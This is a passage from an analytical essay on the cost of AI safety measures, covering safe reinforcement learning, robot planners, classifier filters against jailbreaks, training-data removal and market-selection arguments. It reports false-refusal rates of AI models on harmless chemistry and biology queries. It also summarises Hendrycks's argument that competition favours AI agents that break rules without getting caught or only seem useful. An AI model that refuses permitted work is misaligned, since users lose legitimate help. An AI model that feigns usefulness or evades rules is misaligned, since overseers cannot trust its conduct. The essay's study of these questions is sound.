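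CRAX and the older benchmark Safety-Gymnasium have closely matching tasks in which a four-legged robot has to run below a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian reached a reward of about 3,000 in both, with a cost near the limit of 25, but it took about 1.9 million steps in Safety-Gymnasium and 1.0 million in CRAX. The two versions differ in how they simulate contact with the ground and how they implement PPO, and these differences alone nearly halved the training that a safe agent needed. The comparison had no unconstrained agent, so it doesn't measure how much the safety constraint reduced reward or slowed training.

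The simulator matters far more. CRAX runs on graphics processors and simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium. The experiments took two weeks in total on one processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that they would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

Agents also exceed the limits during training, even if they meet them by the end. P3O, which had the highest safe reward more often than any other method, also had the worst violations during training on nearly every task. On the speed-limit task, it exceeded the cost limit by an average of more than the limit itself. Such violations are harmless in a simulator, but a company that trained physical robots this way would be accepting a weaker safety guarantee.

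### Robot planners that correct their own paths

A moving robot has little time to plan, so a slow safe planner is a handicap. In *ASAP*, Huang, Yue and colleagues (2026) timed planners that generate a whole path at once from random noise, much as image generators produce a picture. This is the most direct measurement of the extra computation that safety requires, because it compares safe and unsafe planners on the same tasks and hardware.

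The fastest planner, MeanFlow, turns noise into a path in one or a few steps, with no safety check. ASAP uses the same model and adds a correction. It calculates how far each point on the path is from the nearest forbidden region and moves any point inside one to the nearest point on its edge. When generation takes several steps, ASAP allows violations early on and removes them by the last step.

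An older planner, Diffuser, builds its path over many small steps. SafeDiffuser adds a safety correction to each step. The table shows planning times in seconds.

| Task | MeanFlow, no safety | ASAP | Diffuser, no safety | SafeDiffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with new obstacles | 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.64 | 17.08 |
| Hopping robot with a height limit | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.03 |
| Robot arm stacking blocks | 0.03 | 0.10 | 21.25 | 68.75 |

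Safety constraints multiplied planning time by roughly 3 to 6 for the newer planner and 3 to 10 for the older one. Even so, the newer planner with the constraints was faster than the older one without them on every task, and about 200 times faster at stacking blocks. ASAP would be fast enough to replan ten times a second on all three tasks, though only just for the robot arm.

The safe planners lost almost no reward. ASAP and MeanFlow had the same average score in the maze and on the hopping task. ASAP scored slightly higher at stacking blocks, but the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. Reward fell only when Huang and colleagues tightened the limits on the arm's joints by 30%, which ruled out movements the task needed.

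The older safe planners were slow because they made so many corrections. When SafeDiffuser made only one correction in the maze, its time fell from 17.08 seconds to 0.86, but its paths then entered the forbidden regions. Until ASAP, a developer who wanted a fast planner of this kind had to accept a weaker safety guarantee. ASAP's better algorithm mostly removed this tradeoff, so most of the extra computation in the earlier planners came from crude methods.

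These constraints are also easier than the ones in the hardness theorems. An obstacle rules out certain positions whatever the robot did earlier, so ASAP can correct each point separately without tracking a running total. Planning time stayed about the same when the number of obstacles in the maze rose from two to five, whereas planning with five separate budgets could have taken much longer.

ASAP's guarantee covers only the points on the planned path, and it requires the planner to know where the obstacles are. Huang and colleagues leave for future work the problem of making corrected paths respect the robot's dynamics, so a robot that failed to follow its path could still hit something. They tested the planner on a real robot arm that handed an ice cream to a person past a juicer. Planning took 0.04 seconds, compared with 0.01 for MeanFlow and 13.23 for SafeDiffuser. The researchers removed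 the juicer for potentially unsafe runs and calculated collisions from its recorded position. None of ASAP's 20 attempts would have touched it.

### Language models that plan for robots

A simpler reason a language model can fail to plan safely is that it doesn't identify the danger. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on DESPITE, a benchmark of household and workplace tasks for robots. In one task, the robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It can do this by leaving the knife on the table, but the safe choice is to put it in a drawer. The model receives a list of available actions and a description of the scene, including the child, but no indication of which actions are dangerous.

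A program then checks whether each plan works and whether it triggers a danger. It also measures how often a model avoids danger regardless of whether its plan works, which Zhang and colleagues treat as safety awareness. On the 1,044 hard tasks, planning ability and safety awareness did not rise together:

| Models | Plans that reach the goal | Plans that avoid danger |
|---|---|---|
| 18 open models, from 3 to 671 billion parameters | 0.4% to 99.3% | 38% to 57% |
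| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 99.6% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% |

Among the open models, a tenfold increase in size added about 27 percentage points to the share of plans that worked, but only 4.5 points to the share that avoided danger. Larger models completed more tasks safely, mainly because more of their plans worked. The share of tasks a model completed safely was close to the product of those two shares, so a model that always found a working plan but avoided danger 57% of the time would complete about 57% of tasks safely.

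Longer reasoning had mixed effects. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reasoned at length before answering, its share of working plans rose by 48 points, to 99.3%, but it still avoided danger only 57% of the time. Two Qwen models produced fewer working plans and fewer safe ones when they reasoned at length. The proprietary models with the highest safety awareness also reason before they answer, but their developers have not published enough about their training to show why they score higher. These results date from November 2025, so current models may do better.

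The models have difficulty recognizing dangers, especially social ones such as interrupting a church service or invading someone's privacy. Planning hardness is not the obstacle here, because Zhang and colleagues kept only tasks for which a conventional planning program had found both a safe plan and an unsafe one. An ordinary planner can avoid a danger once somebody writes it down.

The safe plans are only slightly longer than the unsafe ones. A typical task takes about five actions, and the safe plan adds one, which reduces reward if time matters. Sometimes the safe plan is shorter, as when a robot serves food that is already warm instead of reheating it. The models that avoided danger most often were no worse at planning than the others. GPT-5 had the highest safety awareness and almost never failed to find a working plan. But the study did not compare models that differed only in safety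 training, so we cannot tell from the results how that training affected planning.

### Filters on deployed language models

Chatbot developers often use a separate classifier to check users' requests and the model's answers. This takes computation, and the system loses reward whenever the classifier blocks a harmless request.

Anthropic's classifiers, which protect its Claude models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), need much less computation than they used to. The version in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses one-fortieth as much as a baseline that examines every exchange in full. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computation at about 1%. If both figures describe the same system, the baseline added about 40%.

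Most of the saving comes from checking in two stages. A probe that uses very little compute reads Claude's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it works, and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. According to *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, by the United Nations University (UNU), the probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges. This is a working example of developers reserving compute-heavy safety measures for the few cases that need them.

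The system with the 1% overhead is not obviously weaker. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack got it to answer all eight forbidden test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The 1% excludes the work of developing and testing the classifiers. The classifiers also check text instead of planning under a budget, so neither the 1% nor the 40% is evidence about NP-hardness.

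False refusals have also become rarer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with the 0.38% UNU gives for the previous version.

Losses in some fields are much higher than these averages. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from the MMLU exam, but 26% of those from the much harder GPQA. A student would hardly notice, while a research chemist might switch to another model. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of protection, so a developer could recover some of the lost reward by paying for more computation.

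The pattern is similar in biology. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked three Claude models to screen genetic sequences, some of which encoded toxins, and recorded how often each model refused.

| Model | Refused toxins | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Opus refused almost as many toxins as Sonnet but less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. Most of Sonnet's false refusals were therefore avoidable, and came from failing to tell harmless sequences from toxins. Haiku refused no sequences of either kind.

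Safety training could also make a model reason less well, which would handicap it more than an occasional refusal. The character-training study found only small changes in exam scores, but its models were trained to be risk-averse, not to refuse dangerous requests. To measure how refusal training affects reasoning, a developer would have to test the same model on the same problems before and after the training, and count refusals separately from wrong answers. Otherwise, a model that refused a quarter of the questions on a chemistry exam would score badly even if it could have solved them all.

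### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can limit what a model learns instead of filtering what it says. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download. Filters are of little use for such a model, because whoever runs it can switch them off. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

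The 9.5-point drop is a loss of capability, so it reduces reward for anyone who wants a model that can hack, including people who test their own systems for weaknesses. It has nothing to do with planning, since leaving out training data adds no computation when the model runs, although somebody has to decide which data to remove.

The filtered model remained competitive. When it came out in October, it scored 55 on an index of general ability from the testing company Artificial Analysis (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58, while GPT-6 Astra and two other leading proprietary models scored 53. The filtered model still led the open-weight models on December 3, when *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that it was 93 days behind the best proprietary models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was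 177 days behind.

These rankings cover only the filtered model, so an unfiltered version might have scored higher. Still, any general loss was too small to put Moonshot behind other open-weight developers. But the restriction was mild. Even after Moonshot removed the data, Kimi was far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33% on the same test.

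## When extra computation costs an agent its place in the market

The fifth premise is that competition removes agents that accept a disadvantage for the sake of safety. Dan Hendrycks has made the best-known case for a claim of this kind. Hendrycks argues that natural selection occurs whenever individuals vary, each generation resembles the last, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three conditions, because developers build many kinds, base new versions on old ones and imitate whatever succeeds. Selection then favours agents with weaker restraints. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" will tend to outperform one whose rule is "never break the law", because it has more options. A few careful developers can't stop this, since others will build the less restrained agents and outcompete them.

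In this argument, the lawbreaking agent wins because the best unrestricted policy earns more than the best lawful one. It would still win if both agents could plan instantly, so Hendrycks doesn't need the hardness theorems, and they add little support.

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions without a formal model. Cowen wanted a model to include people's choices about which AIs to use and recommend. Most people don't want a ruthless assistant, he argued, so for a while AIs will evolve to please their users. He also wanted it to include contracts that reward AIs for good work. He thought such contracts might achieve the best possible result with risk-neutral AIs, while risk-averse AIs would shirk too much but still do a fair amount of work. Hendrycks does count usefulness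 among the traits that spread, but adds that an AI can also spread by only seeming useful, so much depends on whether customers can tell which AIs are actually useful.

Armen Alchian proposed in 1950 that markets select the firms that make profits. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) points out that he required only positive profits, not maximum profits. Alchian wrote that, "as in a race, the award goes to the relatively fastest", even if every competitor loafs. Similarly, a safe agent has to keep up with its actual rivals, which also take shortcuts in planning, rather than with a perfect planner.

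Selection can also be slow. In the models of Sidney Winter and Richard Nelson, firms grow by reinvesting their profits, so the most profitable eventually dominate. Suppose two firms start at the same size, and one earns 20% a year on its capital while the other earns 16% because it pays for safety. After ten years the safer firm is 71% as large as its rival, and it takes about 20 years to fall to half. If the gap in returns persists, the safer firm's market share will eventually become negligible, but an AI market could change a lot in 20 years, and so could the gap.

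### When only some actions need the extra computation

A simple model of the cost needs just two numbers. Suppose a share q of an agent's actions costs k times as much as usual, and the rest cost the usual amount. The total cost is then multiplied by

(1 − q) + q·k = 1 + q(k − 1).

With q = 0.1% and k = 100, the factor is 1.099, which matches the 10% overhead in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, posted by Ozzie Gooen in June 2026. If 1% of actions needed 100 times the usual computation, total computation would almost double.

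The share q has to be the dangerous actions' share of computation, not their share of the number of actions. If one action in a thousand is dangerous and already uses 50 times as much computation as an ordinary one, it accounts for almost 5% of the total. Increasing its computation a hundredfold would then multiply the total by 5.7. Long, complicated tasks may well be the dangerous ones, so the 10% figure is probably optimistic for some agents.

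Gooen suggests two ways to limit extra computation to the actions that need it. First, developers can learn which tasks are critical, such as building and deploying frontier AI models or migrating a large company's database. Customers would help identify these tasks, because some would pay a hundred times as much for a more robust agent on their most important work. Second, developers can arrange the work so that little of it is critical, much as companies let a few trusted employees use the bank account and make everyone else send them requests.

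One reader asked Gooen what the "top n% of tasks" was a percentage of, since developers already run classifiers on every prompt. Gooen answered that "top" referred to a task's stakes, while those classifiers mainly block openly hazardous requests.

False alarms can add more computation than the dangerous actions do. Suppose 0.1% of actions are dangerous, and a screen catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 1.1% of actions are then flagged. If each flagged action takes a hundred times the usual computation, the overhead is 109%, compared with 10% without false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the rate at which Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse ordinary traffic, the overhead would be only about 15%. The screen also takes some computation, though this can be as little as 1%.

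In practice, the share of work that triggers a safeguard can be much larger than one action in a thousand. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers diverted requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, along with attempts to copy the model's abilities, to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in just under 5% of sessions, and some of the diverted requests were harmless. Using a weaker model lowers the quality of the response without adding computation. But if a safe agent that needed a hundred times the usual computation had handled 5% of the work, the total computation would have been almost six times as high.

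But the share can fall quickly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related diversions by about 85%. The same reduction in every category would lower the factor of six to about 1.7.

Gooen acknowledges that the approach would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, but doesn't expect this. It could happen under limits on running totals, the kind that make planning NP-hard. In the three-job example, no single job is dangerous, and only the combination exceeds the budget. An agent that accepted the first job without thinking and planned carefully only afterwards could earn at most 180, not 220. An agent has to do the long calculation before the first step, when nothing looks risky yet. Separating out the dangerous actions therefore works well for a catastrophic command or a bank transfer, but less well for the constraints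 that the theorems cover.

### How far behind an overhead puts a developer

An overhead is easier to judge as a delay. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means that it doubled about every nine months. If a safe agent needs F times as much computation as an unsafe one, and the developer's capacity grows at this rate, the developer can run the safe agent on the same scale after

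9 months × log₂ F.

| Actions that cost 100 times as much | Total cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.10 times | 1.2 months |
| 1% | 1.99 times | 9 months |
| 5% | 5.95 times | 23 months |
| All | 100 times | 5 years |

Exact planning under several hard limits would take far longer to become practical. Each extra budget of 50 units multiplies the planner's table by up to 51, which would take more than four years of growth in computing power to offset. Ten such budgets multiply it by up to about 10¹⁷, which would take 42 years, much too long to rely on the trend continuing. Waiting for more computing power can offset a fixed multiple, but not a computation that grows exponentially as designers add constraints.

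The conversion assumes that the developer gets a constant share of the new capacity, that the overhead stays the same multiple, and that an agent's performance depends only on computation. It also assumes that growth continues, although Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown that were not statistically significant. The estimate describes the capacity added each quarter, and total installed capacity grows at the same rate only if the trend lasts long enough.

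Other measures give shorter delays. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, mostly faster than the underlying chips did. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has changed fastest, falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year by Epoch AI's figures, depending on the level.

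| Measure | Change per year | Delay from a 10% overhead | Delay from a hundredfold overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing capacity | 2.5 times | 1.2 months | 5 years |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4 times | 25 days | 3.3 years |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6 times | 23 days | 3 years |
| Cost of fixed performance, slowest fall | 9 times | 16 days | 2.1 years |
| Cost of fixed performance, fastest fall | 900 times | 5 days | 8 months |

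Growth in computing capacity doesn't let the safe developer catch up, because its rivals' capacity grows too. If both grow at the same rate, a developer that needs 10% more computation will always be 1.2 months behind. The delay is how long a safe agent takes to match what an unsafe one can do today, and by then the unsafe one will have improved.

Differences in growth can matter more than the overhead. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computation is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If computing power grew in proportion to spending, a safe developer growing at the faster rate would make up for a 10% overhead in four months, while one growing more slowly than its rival would fall further behind.

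A lag of about a month is also small compared with the lags companies already tolerate. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones. But it also reported that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. With computation that scarce, a developer whose agent needs 10% more of it per request may be unable to buy the extra, and would then have to serve about 9% fewer requests.

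### What can outweigh the cost

Customers compare agents by their total cost, which includes the cost of mistakes as well as the price. Suppose an unsafe agent charges $1 per task and makes a $50,000 mistake once in every 10,000 tasks. Its mistakes cost $5 per task on average, so its total cost is $6. A safe agent that charges $1.10 and avoids nine tenths of the mistakes has a total cost of $1.60. It would remain the better choice until its price reached $5.50. If the safe agent needed a hundred times as much computation for everything it did, and charged $100 as a result, it would lose this customer.

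The example assumes that the customer knows how often each agent fails, but a customer with 1,000 tasks would probably never see a failure from either one. Developers of safe agents therefore need a credible way to show that their agents are reliable, such as independent testing or an offer to pay for mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that customers don't choose models on price alone. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue's study of OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Between May and September 2025, closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open ones 23 cents. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance, yet closed models processed nearly 80% of the tokens. Nagle attributes this partly to the cost of switching and to concerns about reliability,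 regulation and security, and partly to misconceptions about open models.

Customers evidently tolerated a large price difference for a while, which is hard to square with Leike's fear that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive because customers switch so easily. But the study doesn't isolate safety, and OpenRouter handles only about 1% of spending on running AI models. Many customers also evidently switched later, since open models have overtaken closed ones on OpenRouter and now process more than two thirds of the tokens in that comparison.

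Customers will pay more for a reliable agent only if they bear the losses it prevents. If the $50,000 mistake harms somebody else, the customer compares $1 with $1.10 and picks the unsafe agent. Liability can change this by making the developer or the customer pay for the harm, which brings the comparison back to $6 for the unsafe agent against $1.60 for the safe one. It works best for moderate, traceable losses. A company with $1 billion in assets would bear at most a thousandth of the loss from a $1 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to prevent one.

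Rules that bind every competitor deal with this problem more directly. If all developers have to pay the same 10%, prices may rise and customers may buy less, but careful developers don't fall behind careless ones. Developers the rule doesn't reach, such as those in another country, would keep the 1.2-month advantage.

A rule that binds every company can make good safe planning a competitive advantage. If the law required every robot to avoid obstacles, a company whose planner took 0.06 seconds in the maze would have a clear lead over one whose planner took 17 seconds. Such a rule could also place a heavy burden on a few decisions without affecting the rest. For example, Gooen suggests that only vetted agents, perhaps approved by a government, should carry out certain sensitive decisions in AI development.

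### When a small cost decides the contest

A 10% overhead matters much more when the winner takes everything. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarizes a paper co-written by Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, models a competition to develop a dangerous technology. Each competitor divides its spending between safety, which determines the probability of a disaster, and performance, which determines how it compares with its rivals.

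How much this hurts depends on how strongly the contest rewards a small lead. As an illustration, suppose that two developers own the same amount of computing power, that one of them pays a 10% overhead, and that its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 1.1ʳ),

where a larger r makes small leads more decisive. With r = 1, the safe developer wins 48% of the time, so the overhead hardly matters. With r = 10 it wins 28% of the time, and with r = 50 less than 1%. If the prize includes the resources to win the next contest, even the mild disadvantage accumulates.

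Accidents can improve the safe developer's chances. If the careless developer has a 10% chance of an accident that puts it out of the race, the safe developer's chance of winning rises from 48% to 53% when r = 1. When r = 10, it rises from 28% to 35%, which still leaves the safe developer less likely to win than its rival. This assumes that the accident harms only the developer that caused it. A disaster that ruined everyone would give the safe developer no advantage.

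Extra computation does the most harm in contests decided by speed. A robot that replans ten times a second can take 0.05 seconds longer over each plan without any loss, as long as it still finishes in time. But when two trading programs compete for the same mispriced share, the one that is 0.05 seconds slower loses every time, even if its plans are better.

The delay matters only if the agent has to plan while competing. A planner can fill in the table indexed by remaining budget in advance, so the agent only has to look up its next action. This computation still costs money, but it doesn't delay the agent's actions. Safe agents are at the greatest disadvantage where situations are new, answers are urgent and only the fastest answer earns anything.

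### Which investors survive

Economists have also studied whether caution itself is a disadvantage in competition. The question goes back to John Kelly's 1956 work on betting, and *Wealth Dynamics in Competitive Markets* (Blume, 2011) gives a worked example. A gambler plays 50 rounds, with a 2/3 chance of winning each one. In each round, the gambler can bet any part of their wealth and either doubles or loses the stake.

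To maximize expected wealth, the gambler should bet everything in every round. This multiplies wealth by 1.77 million on average, but the gambler ends with nothing unless they win all 50 rounds, which has a probability of about 1 in 640 million.

Kelly's rule is to maximize the average growth rate instead. If the gambler bets a fraction π each time, the growth rate per round is

(2/3) · ln(1 + π) + (1/3) · ln(1 − π),

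which is highest at π = 1/3. The table shows what happens to each dollar under different rules, where the typical result is the one the gambler gets by winning exactly two thirds of the rounds.

| Share of wealth bet each round | Average result | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.18 | $1.18 |
| 10% | $5.15 | $4.14 |
| One third | $194 | $17 |
| 80% | $136,000 | less than $0.01 |
| 100% | $1.77 million | $0 |

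Betting too much or too little reduces long-run growth. A gambler who regularly bets more than about 62% of their wealth will eventually lose nearly all of it, even though their expected wealth keeps rising. One who bets 1% is in no danger of this but falls further behind the Kelly bettor with every round.

The CARA agents that Thornley and MacAskill recommend are too cautious by this standard. With α = 0.01, such an agent would bet about $35 per round whether it owned $100 or $1 million, so its wealth would grow by about $12 per round while a Kelly bettor's grew exponentially. This could be an advantage in an AI that might be misaligned, since its developers don't want it to accumulate resources of its own. It would be a serious handicap in managing a company's investments, which is another reason the agent must not apply the same caution to its user's money.

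*Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) shows that an entrepreneur who maximizes the expected sum of discounted dividends is sure to fail in finite time. The best policy for this goal caps the earnings kept in the firm and pays out the rest. A long enough run of losses can exhaust any fixed reserve, and such a run will eventually come if the firm keeps operating. The policy that makes the firm most valuable to its owners therefore doesn't maximize how long it survives, though the owners may still be content because they have already received the dividends.

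In a market, prices change as traders gain and lose wealth, so Kelly's result doesn't carry over automatically. Blume and Easley found in 1992 that a trader who saves at least as much as everyone else, and divides those savings among assets in proportion to the true probabilities that they will pay, eventually owns everything if nobody else follows an equally good rule. A trader with logarithmic utility, accurate beliefs and enough patience behaves this way. A rational trader can still lose to an irrational one if the rational trader's preferences don't lead to maximizing growth.

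However, caution need not be fatal. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, prove that when markets are complete, meaning that traders can insure against every possible event, and the economy's size is bounded, survival depends only on patience and the accuracy of beliefs. Attitudes to risk make no difference. Two traders, A and B, who trade until neither can gain more without hurting the other will have marginal utilities (the value of one more dollar of consumption) in the ratio

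u′_A / u′_B = constant × (β_B / β_A)ᵗ × (P_B / P_A).

Here β is a trader's discount factor, a measure of patience, and P is the probability the trader assigned in advance to the events that have happened by time t. If A and B are equally patient and have the same beliefs, the ratio never changes, however risk-averse A is, so A's consumption doesn't dwindle away. If B's discount factor is 0.95 and A's is 0.96, the ratio falls by a factor of almost 200 in 500 periods. One more dollar is then worth far more to B than to A because B has so little left.

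Real markets are incomplete, and the results for incomplete markets are less reassuring. Blume and Easley describe how irrational optimists can push the price of an asset so high that rational traders prefer to spend their money now, save less, and eventually disappear from the market. Inefficient firms can also drive out efficient ones, because each firm's profitability depends on prices, and prices depend on which firms hold the capital. An overconfident or inefficient AI developer might therefore outlast a careful one, but computational hardness would not be the cause.

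This theory compares agents' beliefs, patience and attitudes to risk, and assumes that carrying out a strategy uses no resources. Kelly's rule is also easy to plan with. Wealth after many rounds is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, and backward induction can maximize a sum one step at a time. At least in repeated bets like these, the attitude to risk that does best in the long run needs hardly any more computation than a reckless one.

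Computation could still matter indirectly, because forming accurate beliefs takes computation. In the betting game, someone who thinks the chance of winning is 3/4 when it is really 2/3 will bet half their wealth each round and typically turn a dollar into $7, instead of the $17 they would have made with the right estimate. If a safety constraint used up computation that an agent needed for its forecasts, the agent's wealth could likewise grow more slowly. If the extra computation went into estimating the risk of losses more accurately, its wealth could grow faster.
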